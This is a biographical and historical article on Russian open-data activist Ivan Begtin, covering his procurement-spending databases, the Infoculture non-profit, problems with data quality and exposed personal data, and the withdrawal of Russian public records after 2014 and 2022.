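# Ivan Begtin: Open Data, Government Transparency and AI

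## From procurement software to open data, up to 2012

Ivan Begtin (Иван Бегтин) is a programmer and open-data activist whose work has mostly concerned what the Russian state publishes about itself, such as its contracts, websites and statistics. An undated profile on the job site Remote OK, under the name ibegtin, lists the occupations of data engineer, data architect and "open data promoter", and reports more than twenty technology projects and more than ten research projects. His earliest work in this area grew out of software for public procurement, the purchase of goods, works and services by state and municipal bodies. He later directed the Russian non-profit Infoculture, worked on the contracts database Goszatraty (Clearspending) and founded Dateno, a search engine for datasets.

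### Open data

The World Bank's *Unleashing the Potential of Open Data in Russia* (2015) defines open data as data that anyone may freely use and reuse, and that is normally online, digital and machine-readable. Russia's official data portal later defined a machine-readable format as one that software can process without a person first modifying the file, as quoted in Parkhimovich and Gritsenko's *Open Government Data in Russia* (2021).

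An invented contract shows the difference. A district hospital buys 40 beds for 900,000 roubles. It can put the signed contract online as a scanned page, or it can publish this:

| Customer | Supplier | Supplier's tax number | Date signed | Subject | Price, roubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District Hospital | Example LLC | 0000000001 | 12 March 2009 | 40 hospital beds | 900,000 |

Someone who wants to know what the hospital paid for its beds can find the price equally well in a scan or a table row. Rows are more useful when there are a million of them, because a program can add up the prices, sort them, pull out every contract signed under one tax number, or match that number against a register of companies. A scan is an image, so software must first convert it into characters and work out which number is the price, and one misread digit can turn 900,000 into 300,000. Even a perfect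 table is not open data unless people are allowed to republish it.

Open government data was new when Begtin took it up. The United States opened its data portal in May 2009 with 46 datasets, and Britain followed in January 2010 with nearly 2,500, according to Mouromtsev, Vlasov and colleagues in *Development of the St. Petersburg's Linked Open Data Site Using Information Workbench*. Russia, they write, long had no legislation or agreed vocabulary for open data, and different agencies used the term to mean different things. But Russia did have a procurement law with unusually broad publication requirements.

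### Procurement software and law 94-FZ

Begtin knew that law from working on procurement systems. According to two biographies from the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open data, he spent more than six years on procurement automation and e-government. He worked as a programmer, systems architect and project manager at several Russian system integration companies, which combine equipment and software from many vendors into one working system for a client. The second biography adds that the clients were both corporate and governmental. Neither biography includes employers' names or dates.

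Federal Law No. 94-FZ dates from 21 July 2005 and applied from the start of 2006. Before then, according to the Russian government's account in UNCTAD's *Competition Policy and Public Procurement* (2012), each level of government bought under its own rules, and bidders had no easily accessible source of information on tenders. The law made publication compulsory from the first notice to the fulfilment of the contract.

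The details are in the Federal Antimonopoly Service's *Federal Law No. 94-FZ* (2011), an English text with amendments up to that year. Article 16 required customers to post the purchase notice, the tender documents and any changes to them, the minutes of the procurement commission, and complaints with the decisions on them, all free to read. Article 18 set up a register of signed contracts. Each entry listed the customer, the source of the money, the procurement method, the date, the subject, the price, the period of execution and the supplier, and later entries recorded changes, payment or termination. Customers had three working days after signing to submit the main details, and the keeper of the register had three more to post them. Contracts involving state secrets went into a separate register closed to the public.

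On paper, then, the law required millions of records almost exactly like the row in the table above, but it specified much less about their form. Regional customers published on their regions' own procurement sites. Balsevich, Pivovarova and Podkolzina point out in *The Information Transparency of Public Procurement in Russian Regions* that the law set no standard for the design or content of those sites, and they found that transparency differed significantly between regions. A single national site, zakupki.gov.ru, became fully operational only on 1 January 2011.

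Bidders noticed the lack of information. *Information Transparency in Public Procurement*, a paper on the Russian system, cites a pilot survey at a 2009 procurement forum in which 21.4% of respondents linked competition to the lack of information on current purchases, and 23.2% to the lack of information on the rules of the procedure. The paper attributes this to the absence of standard rules for presenting documents on the regional sites.

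The registers were also hard to analyse. Begtin described them in 2010 as "just tables, DOC, XLS and PDF files", with no analysis or visualisation. To extract a table from a web page, a programmer has to write code for that particular site, and a redesign can break it. A word-processor file (DOC) may give the price in the middle of a sentence. A spreadsheet (XLS) has columns, but one office may put a supplier's name and address in a single cell while another uses two. A PDF often records each character's position on the page but not which column it belongs to, and some PDFs contain only a scan. A person can read any one of these files, but comparing a hundred thousand of them requires building software, and as far as Begtin knew, nobody had turned the material into a public service.

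### The spending database of July 2010

The service Begtin announced that month was called RosGosZatraty ("Russian Government Spending") and was located at rosspending.ru. It opened at an economic forum in Tver, two days before Begtin (2010) told the Open Knowledge Foundation's open-government mailing list about it on 10 July. The Institute of Contemporary Development, a non-profit fund with President Dmitry Medvedev on its board, initiated the project. Begtin was the project manager and represented the small software company behind the project.

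The contracts came from data the Federal Treasury had disclosed over the previous three years, so the project needed no special access. Begtin called the result a "mashup", a site that combines data others have already published. The announcement does not describe the code, but it lists what the database held for 2007 to 2009: 1,390,704 individual contracts, 26,654 government bodies, 137 high-level agencies (some since dissolved) and 266,032 suppliers. The database also included 1,306 presidential grants. The mailing-list message gives about 1.4 million federal contracts and about 210,000 more from regional governments, so the announcement's contract count probably covers only federal contracts.

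To produce counts like these from the registers, a program has to match the "Example LLC" in one contract to the "Example LLC" in another and file both contracts under one supplier. Once it has done that for every customer and supplier, people can use the database to look up organisations as well as single documents. Visitors could search, open the details of any contract or grant, and read ready-made reports.

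The reports show which questions Begtin thought were worth asking. One ranked the major suppliers in each industry, and another ranked the largest IT contracts. A third listed contracts with too short a time frame. A deadline that no newcomer could meet favours a firm that knew about the order beforehand, though a buyer may also have good reasons for a tight deadline. The fourth listed suppliers that depended "too much" on major customers, and those that got the most money from sole-source purchases, where the customer buys from a chosen firm without competition.

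A supplier's dependence on one customer is the share of its earnings that comes from its biggest customer, which is easy to calculate once the contract data is in a table. A firm with 10 million roubles of state contracts, 9 million of them from one ministry, scores 90%. Begtin's announcement gives no threshold for "too much" or "too short", and a high score proves nothing by itself, since a maker of specialised equipment may have only one possible buyer. The reports were a way to decide which contracts to read first.

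Begtin also listed the site's gaps: no data export, no API (an interface through which other programs can request data) and little visualisation. Without an export or API, visitors could view the joined data but not download and reuse it, so the site gave the public a good view of the registers but did not yet meet the definition of open data.

Outsiders were still impressed. In September, Global Voices' *Russia* (2010), a survey of Russian transparency sites, criticised the official procurement sites for their poor interfaces and low data accessibility, and called Rosspending the best visualisation of Russian government data so far. The survey listed Rosspending under "official and semi-official" sites, which seems fair given who initiated it. On the mailing list, Sören Auer (2010) of the University of Leipzig wrote that the project seemed to "catapult Russia to the forefront of open public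 data", and asked whether the data would also be published as Linked Data. Linked Data gives every region, agency or company a web address as its identifier, so that datasets from different countries can refer unambiguously to the same thing.

Begtin replied that he liked the idea and had already modelled Russia's regions in that form, but did not expect the spending site to do the same that year. Officials could by now grasp that open data was a valuable resource, he said, but explaining to them why metadata (a dataset's title, publisher, date and format) should also be linkable was "nearly impossible". He thought that if it happened anywhere, it would be at OpenGovData.ru.

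### OpenGovData.ru and the government's own websites

OpenGovData.ru was a data catalogue, a site that lists datasets together with their metadata. Begtin described it in another guest post for the Open Knowledge Foundation, which again introduced him as a member of its Working Group on Open Government Data. The catalogue was a private, non-profit attempt to gather all Russian public government datasets in one place, with a public API and a discussion group for people doing similar work. When he wrote the post, Begtin counted about 288 datasets listed as data sources, 33 documents regulating access to information, and 5 datasets published as structured data. These counts suggest that many Russian government datasets were available at that date, but programs could use very few of them directly.

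Two sister projects similarly collected and counted data on the state's presence online. Goslyudi.ru ("Government People") gathered posts from about 238 blogs by officials and politicians and ranked the blogs by readership and how much they published. It also listed sites that were called government blogs but had no feed and no way to leave a comment.

GovWeb.ru, the more serious of the two projects, set out to list government bodies and their websites, with sponsorship from the news site Polit.ru. A 2009 law on access to information, 8-FZ, required government bodies to own their websites' domains, but Begtin wrote that most officials did not know how many such bodies and sites existed. For each site, the project recorded the technology it used, the errors a standard page validator reported, and the domain's registered owner as listed in public WHOIS records.

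The catalogue already showed anomalies when it covered 2,762 government bodies and 2,133 websites. Private individuals held 108 of the domains and private companies another 172, mostly web developers who had "forgotten" to hand them over. Those 280 domains amount to about one for every eight websites listed. Another 30 sites were on servers outside Russia and 25 were on free hosting services. These were early numbers, since Begtin expected the finished catalogue to reach about 10,000 sites. The method needed nothing from the agencies because every fact came from records that anybody could look up, one at a time.

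### Published, but was it correct?

A database built from public registers also contains their mistakes. Begtin's team tested the procurement data in 2009, 2011 and 2013, and Begtin (2013), in *Russian open data*, reported errors in the supplier details of about 1.3% of contracts and in the descriptions of about 5%. The most common error was a wrong identification code for an organisation. Programs use these codes to join records, so a wrong code can split one supplier into two or assign its contracts to another. If the 1.3% rate held for the federal contracts in the 2010 database, about 18,000 of them had errors in their supplier details.

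Some of the errors were deliberate. Officials who wanted to keep outside bidders away from a tender could publish it, as the law required, but misspell it so that searches would miss it. They replaced Cyrillic letters with identical-looking Latin ones, put stray hyphens inside words ("mi-lk"), or packed up to ten mistakes into a sentence. Begtin's team had studied the practice since 2009. In 2013 research with the Higher School of Economics in Moscow and an association of procurement institutions, the team found about 12,000 cases. Prosecutors and procurement inspectors then audited the bodies involved.

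By the summer of 2011, Begtin was calling disclosure without method "unqualified transparency". *Unqualified Transparency* (Begtin, 2011) applies the term to laws that require publication, in this case of every contract above 100,000 roubles (then about $3,300), without setting rules for data formats or quality control. Begtin also argued that the procurement rules had never been meant for public use. In his view, their real purpose was to bring other agencies and local authorities under the control of the Federal Antimonopoly Service, and transparency was the respectable justification. His second example was official statistics, which were online only through an "e-service" that provided one small table per request, so nobody could download the full set.

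The government gave a different account in its submission to UNCTAD a year later. It listed openness among the law's main goals, claimed savings of more than 1,448 billion roubles between 2006 and 2011, and reported over 8 million hits a day on the procurement site. Those figures do not really answer Begtin's complaint. Since 209,500 purchasing bodies had to register on the site, heavy traffic is little evidence that an outsider can trust a given record. Begtin's claim about motive is an insider's interpretation, and he offers no document to support it. His claim about data quality is much better supported, and the Treasury in effect conceded it. After the 2011 report, its officials met Begtin's team, set up their own monitoring of data quality and, by his account, fixed most of the critical errors.

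Official interest in open data began in early 2012. Medvedev had set up a working group to design an "Open Government" system, and Begtin, by then also Linked Data lead at the Russian office of the web standards body W3C, joined its subgroup on innovation. In *Some thoughts about Russian Open Government and Open Data*, Begtin (2012) told a mailing list that 99% of the experts there did not understand what open data was. One had insisted at length that it meant OData, a Microsoft protocol for exchanging data between systems, and that confidential data sent between agencies over OData would count as open. Begtin asked the list how to persuade such people. In May 2012 a presidential decree ordered government bodies to publish open data.

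## Infoculture, Goszatraty and advisory work, 2012 to 2020

The May 2012 decree gave open data official standing in Russia, and within a year Begtin was running Infoculture (Информационная культура), a Moscow non-profit that promotes it. Infoculture builds databases from public records, studies what the state publishes, archives government websites and teaches people to work with data.

### Who founded Infoculture, and who paid for it

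On 12 March 2012, Begtin was signing his mailing-list messages with OpenGovData.ru and W3C Russia. On 3 March 2013, he signed *A lot of new Russian news and open government projects* (Begtin, 2013) as director of Infoculture, so the organisation probably began between those dates.

Sources call Begtin both "founder" and "co-founder", but "co-founder" is more exact. In *An Open Government Update from Russia*, Begtin wrote of "me and other co-founders". *Openness of the State in Russia* (Batuev and Ustinov, 2022), a report from the Accounts Chamber, the state audit body, lists Vasily Burov as another co-founder. *Information on the Members of the Public Council*, from the statistics agency Rosstat, calls Begtin "director, founder", but the Russian word for "founder", *учредитель*, can equally describe one of several founders.

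Infoculture was a non-profit partnership (НП), a form with members, in August 2013, when *School of Open Data* (Izmestyeva, 2013) announced a free course that Begtin was about to teach with Open Government's support. By January 2016 an autonomous non-profit organisation (АНО), which has no members, had become its legal successor, according to *Open Data Annual Report* (Begtin, Vovk and Sakoyan, 2016). Begtin directed both and was still director in 2020.

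Begtin and colleagues wrote that apart from a few foundations, practically nobody in Russia funded non-profit open-data projects, so people ran them privately or as short-lived political projects. In a 2017 GitHub discussion, Begtin said he could not get foreign grants in Russia. By then he was maintaining a cleaned list of about 200,000 public bodies as part of a commercial project, APICrafter, because he had found no non-commercial way to do it.

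Infoculture was funded largely by project work. Its *Public Report for 2019* lists income of 29.7 million roubles, of which 7.0 million came from donations, 0.9 million from the founders, and 21.6 million from project clients and sponsors. The largest client was Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, at 8.3 million. In 2020, according to the *Public Report for 2020*, income fell to 20.3 million, of which 10.4 million came from a single state contract to prepare teaching materials and guides to data sources for an academy that trains officials. The largest client's share of income, the measure of customer dependence used on Begtin's 2010 spending site, was therefore 28% in 2019 and 51% in 2020, with a state client in both years.

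### The 2013 law and the advisory councils

Law 112-FZ of 7 June 2013 added open data provisions to two existing laws, the general law on information (149-FZ) and the 2009 access law (8-FZ). Further rules that summer specified which information the authorities had to publish as open data and set technical requirements for doing so. This was an advance on the 2005 procurement law, which had barely covered format.

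In *Russian open data current state of mind*, Begtin (2013) counted about five regions with open government portals and predicted that every region would have an open data portal the next year. But he also found officials "not really very motivated", and wrote that activists had to fight for anything sensitive, including official statistics. Licensing was another obstacle, because parts of the Civil Code conflicted with Creative Commons, a standard set of permissions for reuse. In March 2013 Begtin reported that no Russian data carried an open licence. The next official document, the government's *Concept of Openness of Federal Executive Bodies* (2014), was weaker than the law, because the order approving it, issued in January 2014 by Medvedev, by then prime minister, only recommended that agencies follow it.

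Begtin took part in this policy through several advisory seats:

| Body | Begtin's role | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Open Data Council, under the government's Open Government commission | Member | By March 2013 |
| Expert Council under the government | Member | In a biography from October 2013 or later |
| Civil council of the Federal Treasury | Member | In the same biography |
| Public council of Rosstat, the statistics agency | Member | Undated, probably 2015 or later |
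| Open Knowledge Foundation | Ambassador for Russia, co-founder of the local group | From 2013 |

The Open Knowledge Foundation's biography mentions Russia joining the foundation's network in October 2013, so it was written then or later. None of these seats gave Begtin power over an agency. The government's *Regulation on the Expert Council* (2012), for instance, describes a consultative body that organises expert reviews of government decisions and gathers questions from civil society for the prime minister. The Open Data Council did start with a target of 500 valuable datasets by 13 July 2013.

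### Goszatraty

Goszatraty (clearspending.ru) opened in April 2014. It took up the idea of the 2010 spending site and added the data export and API that the earlier site lacked. Infoculture's 2019 report calls Goszatraty a project of the Committee of Civil Initiatives (КГИ), founded by former finance minister Alexei Kudrin, and describes Infoculture as the committee's partner. Begtin and colleagues likewise list the committee as client or sponsor and Infoculture as developer.

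The database is a regularly updated copy of the official procurement data. The Treasury now offered contract data in bulk, free and machine-readable, though without a licence, so copying it no longer required writing code for each regional site. The official portal was still awkward for ordinary visitors. Anna Sakoyan, a data journalist at Infoculture, explained in *From transparency to using the data* (2015) that its search could be very slow, it was often offline for maintenance, and nobody could look up a particular supplier's contracts. Goszatraty let people search by supplier, customer or keyword. It also had a section for contracts that looked suspicious, such as purchases of luxury goods or entries with distorted information.

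Goszatraty covers contracts under three laws. 94-FZ governed state and municipal purchases until the end of 2013, when 44-FZ replaced it, and 223-FZ covers state-owned companies and similar buyers. The site sorts its data into tables of customers, suppliers and contracts. One customer record, which a developer copied into a GitHub discussion in 2015, belongs to the office of a municipal newspaper in Millerovo, a town in the Rostov region. It gives the office's name, addresses and phone number, and lists three contracts under 223-FZ in 2014, worth a total of 1,145,205.92 roubles, and none in 2012 or 2013.

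The tables are linked by the organisation's codes, above all the taxpayer number, or INN, which Begtin recommended in the same discussion as the best identifier for a Russian public body. An organisation's INN has ten digits, and the last is a check on the other nine. The newspaper's is 6149004988. To check it, a program multiplies the first nine digits by 2, 4, 10, 3, 5, 9, 4, 6 and 8 respectively, adds up the results (217 here) and divides by 11. The remainder is 8, which matches the last digit. (A remainder of 10 would count as 0.) The test catches almost all errors in a single digit, but it can't detect a valid number that belongs to a different company.

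A supplier's branches share its INN but have separate registration codes, called KPP, so a program that matches on both codes will treat each branch as a separate supplier. In 2019 Infoculture built an extra tool, "Goszatraty. Branches", to connect the branches.

The bulk downloads were available by October 2014. Nitsa (2014) reported in *Open Data on State Contracts Can Now Be Freely Downloaded* that they covered all years under the three laws and included the lists of customers and suppliers. They had no documentation, but field names such as "legalAddress" are mostly self-explanatory. The customer file of February 2015 had about 274,000 entries. When the developer asked whether another project could use it, Begtin said yes but warned that the supplier file was often out of date.

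The API is for people who want a few records rather than the whole file. A program can fetch one record by its number, search the text, or filter by fields, according to the instructions for *clearspending*, a JavaScript package for using the API. One sample request retrieves contracts worth 10,000 to 50,000 roubles with customers in region 05 (Dagestan), the most expensive first. Outside developers built several apps on the API, including a map of where the money came from and went in 2013 contracts above 500 million roubles.

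As of the 2019 report, Goszatraty held 37 million contracts and covered 319,000 customers and 1.5 million suppliers. A year later it held 43 million contracts and covered 1.8 million suppliers. Daily traffic, however, was about the same in 2019 as in 2015. Sakoyan put it at roughly five thousand unique visits a day in 2015, and the site had 1.85 million visits in all of 2019. Many visitors were citizen activists who had googled a local institution or company. Sakoyan wanted more journalists to use the site, but said few of them knew such data existed.

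### What did the regions pay for Arbidol?

Sakoyan (ansakoy on GitHub) published a short program, *clearspending API*, that compares what public buyers in each region paid for Arbidol, an antiviral drug widely sold in Russia. The program shows how much work it takes to get a price from a contract database.

For each region and year from 2012 to 2015, the program searches Goszatraty for contracts that mention the drug, which the API returns in pages of 50. A hospital may buy dozens of medicines in one contract, so the program keeps only the product lines with "Arbidol" in the name. If a line has no quantity, the program divides the total cost by the unit price, and if the total is missing, it multiplies the unit price by the quantity. It then adds up the costs and quantities for the region, divides total cost by total quantity to get an average price, and saves the results in a CSV file for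 each year.

The price calculation has to account for units. In an invented example, one hospital buys 2,000 packs for 400,000 roubles, and another buys "3", measured in thousands of packs, for 750,000. The region has paid 1,150,000 roubles for 5,000 packs, or 230 each. A program that ignored the unit would divide by 2,003 and get 574 roubles. Sakoyan's code checks for the unit code that means thousands of packs and multiplies the quantity by 1,000.

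Packs also come in different sizes and strengths, so a high average does not prove overpayment. The program requests only contracts under 44-FZ, which took effect in 2014, so its results for 2012 and 2013 would be nearly empty. It would also miss any product name disguised with look-alike Latin letters.

Begtin and colleagues used contract data to look up what the state had paid for its open data portal, data.gov.ru. They found four contracts worth 45.2 million roubles, including 7 million to create and maintain the site and 25.5 million to develop and support it. They also linked to both contractors' Goszatraty profiles, which showed what else the state had bought from them.

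### The 2015 study

That calculation appears in an appendix to Infoculture's first broad survey of Russian open data, which Begtin, Ksenia Vovk and Sakoyan finished in January 2016. They assessed official data in the 14 priority areas of the Open Data Charter, which the G8 countries, including Russia, had signed in 2013. For each area they checked whether the data were online, their licence, format and volume, whether and on what terms people could download them, and how promptly agencies updated them.

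At least 12 of the 14 areas had some data. The exceptions were research, where a non-profit library did what no official body was doing, and international development. Missing licences were the most common fault. Bulk downloads were also rare, and some data, such as train times, were on web pages with no download option. Finance and statistics had the best results, and Begtin and colleagues called Russia one of the world leaders in financial openness. They were much less satisfied with the data on health, science, education and law enforcement. The health ministry's open data, for example, lacked up-to-date information on the state of medical institutions and the results of health programmes.

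They also audited the Ministry of Economic Development, which was in practice the lead ministry for open data and wrote the guidance for everyone else. Three of its 33 portals published all their data, five published some and 25 published none, including one that hosted advice on how to publish open data. The count is a bit harsh because it includes an inactive discussion forum and some sites that required a login, but most of the ministry's portals would have failed even without those.

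Russia stayed about halfway down the Global Open Data Index, an international ranking, from 2013 to 2015. Its rank fell from 32nd in 2013 to 45th in 2014 and 61st in 2015, but the index grew from 60 territories to 97 and then 122. Russia's score did not change between 2013 and 2014.

### The inverted pyramid

At the St Petersburg economic forum in June 2019, Begtin called the Russian approach to open data an inverted pyramid. He said the financial and economic part of government was very open, while access to data on the quality of life was extremely poor. In the invented example of the hospital contract, a citizen could find out what the hospital paid for its 40 beds but would struggle to find out how its patients fared.

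Begtin said that officials held data back because its quality was poor, but that the quality would not improve until they published it. The Treasury's repairs to its contract data after 2011 partly support his view, though publication alone had not been enough, since the Treasury made the repairs only after outsiders had tested the data and complained.

The occasion for the speech was a new rating of 22 ministries and 50 other federal bodies, covering information, open data and dialogue with the public. Infoculture concluded that Russia had the necessary laws but applied them poorly. It called the result "inertial openness", with no real orders from the president or prime minister and no clear public demand behind it. The 2020 edition, which Infoculture produced with the Accounts Chamber and a policy research centre, rated three of 72 bodies as highly open and put 38 in the low category.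 The same partners examined 50 of the 876 federal information systems. Eight were highly open, and 29 had low openness or were almost closed.

The Accounts Chamber also had its own spending portal, spending.gov.ru, a state site separate from Goszatraty. Begtin worked on it and described it as one of his projects, without specifying his role. Kudrin, who had founded the committee behind Goszatraty, headed the Accounts Chamber in these years, when it was one of Infoculture's closest partners in the state.

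### Was official openness for show?

Begtin had doubts about the Open Government working group from the start. In March 2012 he complained that it was full of officials and business lobbyists, had nobody from civil society, and focused more on government performance than transparency. One of its tasks was to prepare Russia to join the Open Government Partnership, an international alliance whose members make commitments on openness. Russia withdrew its signature from the partnership's declaration in 2013. The Freedom of Information Foundation, a Russian group, said it was "deeply concerned" about the new course. The partnership published the foundation's statement under Ivan Pavlov's name, in a post with "Sovereign Openness" in the title.

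Jvirblis argued in *The Russian Government 'Embraces' Transparency* that the state keeps data accessible only as long as the data do not discredit the state or expose corrupt and incompetent officials. He pointed to Moscow's data portal, which was huge but had no essential information about policing or crime rates, and to a security service bill to restrict the property register that anti-corruption investigators relied on. He also called most of the public councils attached to government bodies "a complete farce" that often did not meet. Begtin sat on two councils of this general kind, at the Treasury and Rosstat.

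Begtin came closest to an answer in the 2015 study, where he and his co-authors conceded a good deal. They wrote that open data had turned from a policy instrument into publicity for the government, and that this had put activists off. They were just as blunt about the Open Data Council, on which Begtin had served. A federal minister chaired the 25-member council, which published instructions drafted in advance, while a comparable British group published minutes. The security service's plans for the property register were outside the council's remit.

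They differed from Jvirblis on the cause. They blamed the general quality of Russian public administration more than a deliberate choice about what to hide, so they proposed new institutions. One forum would deal with political accountability, including election results and officials' income declarations, and others would deal with data that businesses wanted. A new council under the president would include the security service and the communications regulator, neither of which took part in the existing discussions. This council would have had more authority than the old one but would have depended just as much on the goodwill of the people whose records were at stake.

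Jvirblis's charge does not fit procurement well. Contracts can embarrass officials as much as almost any other record, yet the state was publishing them by the million while Goszatraty flagged the luxury purchases. The gaps Begtin listed in March 2013 support the charge better. They included census data, which were hard to get from the statistics agency, and "political open data" such as election results and campaign finances, which were scarce.

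## Exposed personal data and the closing of public records, 2013 to 2022

The contracts in Goszatraty name people as well as organisations, and some of those people wrote to Infoculture asking it to delete them. Begtin discussed their requests in *Privacy in Open Data*, a short essay for the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank on international security. The essay is undated but was probably written in 2014 or 2015. It cites the open data law of June 2013 and the procurement law that took effect in 2014, and Begtin signed it as director of the non-profit partnership, which had a legal successor by January 2016.

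### How a record can expose someone

Begtin's main worry in the essay is re-identification, which means working out personal data about someone by combining several datasets. Suppose the statistics agency publishes an anonymised census table with a row for a divorced 43-year-old vet who lives in a certain village and has three children. If the local clinic's website names the village's only vet, anyone who reads both knows that this person is divorced. Begtin wrote that the risk arises once a dataset leaves the controlled environment of the agency that holds it.

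Begtin took his controls from the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. Its rules called on governments to encourage open data but put privacy first, and to recognise the risk of re-identification. Governments should also hold a proper public debate before any plan to commercialise anonymised data, submit anonymisation techniques to expert review, and give people a safe way to report privacy breaches. Russia still published little anonymised data, so Begtin treated these rules as wishes for the near future. He wanted the state to open data on school quality, crime and the census, but to think through every likely use first. His own proposal for common rules and a national infrastructure for state data was much vaguer.

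The deletion requests were a more immediate problem. At least one person a month sent one, often a former sole trader. When a company closes, the official register changes its status, but a sole trader who closes a business becomes a private person again, finds the old contracts online and wants them removed. Russian law, however, does not treat state contracts as official or commercial secrets, and the registration data were also public.

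Begtin distinguished this kind of publication from a leak. He wrote that releasing a dataset is almost always a decision by the agency responsible for it, but that officials also make many mistakes and release information that should have stayed closed. PDFs, which also made contracts hard to analyse, make these mistakes hard to find because someone has to look through many documents by hand.

### The search of 2018 and 2019

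Begtin later searched for such mistakes systematically. He described the results in three blog posts in late April 2019 and then took them to the Russian news outlet RBC, which published its own investigation on 15 May. According to ZDNet's *Russian government sites leak passport and personal data for 2.25 million users*, he examined 50 government portals, an electronic bidding platform that state agencies used, and government certification centres, which issue the digital certificates people use to sign electronic documents. Begtin found 23 sites exposing SNILS numbers, which identify people in Russia's social insurance system, and 14 exposing passport details, though some sites may be in both counts.

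Getting this data required no hacking. Some files were in open web directories, which are folders whose contents a server lists for any visitor, and an ordinary search engine could find them. Other details were in digital signature files, which include a certificate so that the recipient can check who signed. Davies (2019) reports in *2.2 Million Passport Details Of Russian Citizens Leaked Online* that these certificates contained the signer's name, workplace, position, email address, taxpayer number, SNILS and sometimes more. An agency that posted the signature file beside the document therefore published these details too, although they were not visible in the document itself.

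### Where "2.25 million" came from

In April, Begtin reported about 2.2 million records on electronic trading platforms, where suppliers compete for contracts. In May, he reported a separate finding that the passport data of 360,000 people were on at least eight government websites. The Moscow Times, which distinguished the two findings in its report of 15 May 2019, traced 300,000 of the May entries to the Federal Treasury.

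The newspaper called the April records "passport entries", which is probably too broad. Davies divides them into passport data in companies' decisions to approve major transactions and details from signature files, which included SNILS numbers but, on this list, no passport numbers. The number of passports exposed in April was therefore probably below 2.2 million, though Davies doesn't give the size of each group.

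Many outlets then merged the findings. Silicon UK's *Russian Websites Leak Valuable Passport Data* reported that 2.25 million people's data was on misconfigured websites, mostly government ones. ITPro's *Sensitive data of 2.25 million Russians exposed online* opened with the same claim, but later gave the 360,000 separately and placed the 2.25 million records on the sites of certification centres. The 2.25 million figure is roughly the April count of 2.2 million, attached to the government websites that made news in May. Adding the 360,000 to the April count would give 2.56 million.

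The smaller finding was arguably more embarrassing, because RBC's reporters found the personal details of two former deputy prime ministers, Arkady Dvorkovich and Anatoly Chubais, and of Alexander Zhukov, a deputy chairman of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. In remarks that The Threat Report published in translation, Begtin said the list covered only the part of the state's resources he had managed to document half a year earlier.

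### "If necessary"

Begtin had first alerted the authorities about eight months before the RBC article, in September or October 2018. He told ZDNet that he had notified Roskomnadzor, the regulator for communications and personal data, several times, and that it had claimed that disclosing the data was legal. The regulator repeated this in May. Its spokesperson told ITPro that publication fell under article 6 of the personal data law, because other laws sometimes require a body to make personal data public. Roskomnadzor also denied that the information on the Justice Ministry's website included passport data.

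The Treasury told RBC it would "take measures to prevent this from happening again, if necessary". Neither body announced a fix, and Begtin told ZDNet that the data were still online. The Moscow Times put the fine for such a breach at 75,000 roubles per person, which would come to 27 billion roubles for 360,000 people, but this was theoretical because the regulator denied any violation.

Roskomnadzor had a valid argument about some of the records, because procurement law did require publication of the decisions approving major transactions. But Davies attributes the founders' passport details in them to the way Russian companies usually draft such documents, and the decisions could be published with the passport numbers blacked out. Begtin listed errors in legislation among the causes, along with poor work by developers and regulators and officials' reluctance to act on what they knew. That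 makes his earlier two-way distinction too simple, because an official could comply with the law and still expose someone's passport details.

According to its annual report, Infoculture held an online discussion in 2020 about leaks from state systems and published advice on anonymising data properly. It also covered the investigation in teaching materials it prepared for the academy that trains officials. That November, while discussing the digital services introduced during the pandemic, Begtin accused the state of abusing citizens' data and profiting from it instead of regulating its use.

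### Closing the registers

Other records were disappearing while passport numbers stayed online. In an interview for Meduza's *Russia’s open-data regression* (July 2022), Begtin dated the decline to 2014, saying, "Some things vanished instantly, while others have deteriorated over the course of eight years." Russia had wanted to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies that valued freedom of information. New openness bodies had also given middle-class protesters in Moscow and St Petersburg something to join. After Russia annexed Crimea, it lost its place in the G8 and its path to the OECD, and therefore much of its reason to continue with openness.

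The publication figures are compatible with this, although Cedar-Kollektiv (2024), in *Die Open Data-Lage in Russland während des Krieges*, found that uploads to the national open data portal peaked in 2017. By early 2023, 60% of the portal's datasets had never been updated and 30% had never been downloaded, which fits Begtin's explanation that officials kept filling portals out of inertia because they cost little to keep.

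Public records that investigators used became harder to access. In 2016, codes replaced the names of Prosecutor General Yuri Chaika's sons in the property register after opposition politician Alexei Navalny's foundation investigated them. A 2017 law let officials remove information about themselves and their families from public registers. From 2019, companies under sanctions or registered in Crimea could hide data in the company register, and the government later extended this to firms at risk of sanctions, Kommersant (2026) reports. Closure has also been hard to reverse. A bill to simplify reopening these company entries passed only its second reading in October 2026.

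Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 greatly accelerated the closing of public records. By July, at least ten agencies had withdrawn data, according to the data project To Be Precise. Its count had risen to at least 17 by May 2023 (Goble, *Moscow Classifies More Data but Loosens Control on Some Businesses Need*, 2023). The central bank stopped publishing details of its reserves in March 2022 (The Bell, *Data blackout*), and the customs service stopped publishing trade statistics (FREE Policy Briefs, *Russia's Data Warfare*, 2023). Begtin noticed that large sanctioned companies had deleted the web pages about their board members, and that the Treasury had dropped some of its monthly reports on budget spending.

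Cedar-Kollektiv counted nearly 600 datasets that federal bodies removed from the open data sections of their websites in about two and a half years. Another 360 vanished when the national portal closed "for maintenance" in March 2023, because the agencies never posted them again. The study sorted notable cases by the official or likely motive:

| Kind of data | Datasets closed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
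| Infrastructure lists and agency addresses | 127 | Power stations, transmission lines |
| Social and economic problems | 96 | Crime, pollution, small loans |
| Economic data that could help sanctions | 93 | Foreign trade, state purchases, fuel production |
| War-related data that journalists could use | 12 | Deaths from external causes, number of prisoners |

The number of removed datasets is a poor measure of the loss, because a dataset can range from a single figure for one year to two decades of figures. About a sixth of the removed files contained only administrative details such as addresses and telephone numbers, while people had used many of the 12 war-related datasets to estimate Russia's military losses. The count also excludes registers and statistical reports. About 1,800 datasets remained on agency sites, though a third of them had not been updated for at least two years.

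The official reason was protection from sanctions. Carnegie Politika (2022) thought it more likely that the Kremlin was afraid to publish the figures. Begtin told Meduza that the government didn't want to help other countries enforce sanctions and also wanted "to avoid causing panic among the population and among businesses". The English edition of the Cedar study, *State of Open Data in Russia during the War*, describes the closure of data as gradual, slowed by bureaucratic inertia and by mid-level officials protecting their areas of control. Individual officials often decided to remove files without a direct order from above.

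The withdrawals continued after 2022. A law of February 2023 let the government suspend publication of any economic indicator, and in April the government used it to withhold figures on oil and gas output, according to OSW's *The credibility of Russian economic statistics is a growing problem* (2023). By 2025 the withdrawals had shifted mainly to demographic data. Goble (2025) reports that the authorities had published neither summary data on causes of death nor regional life expectancy figures since 2024.

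### What Infoculture lost, and what it could save

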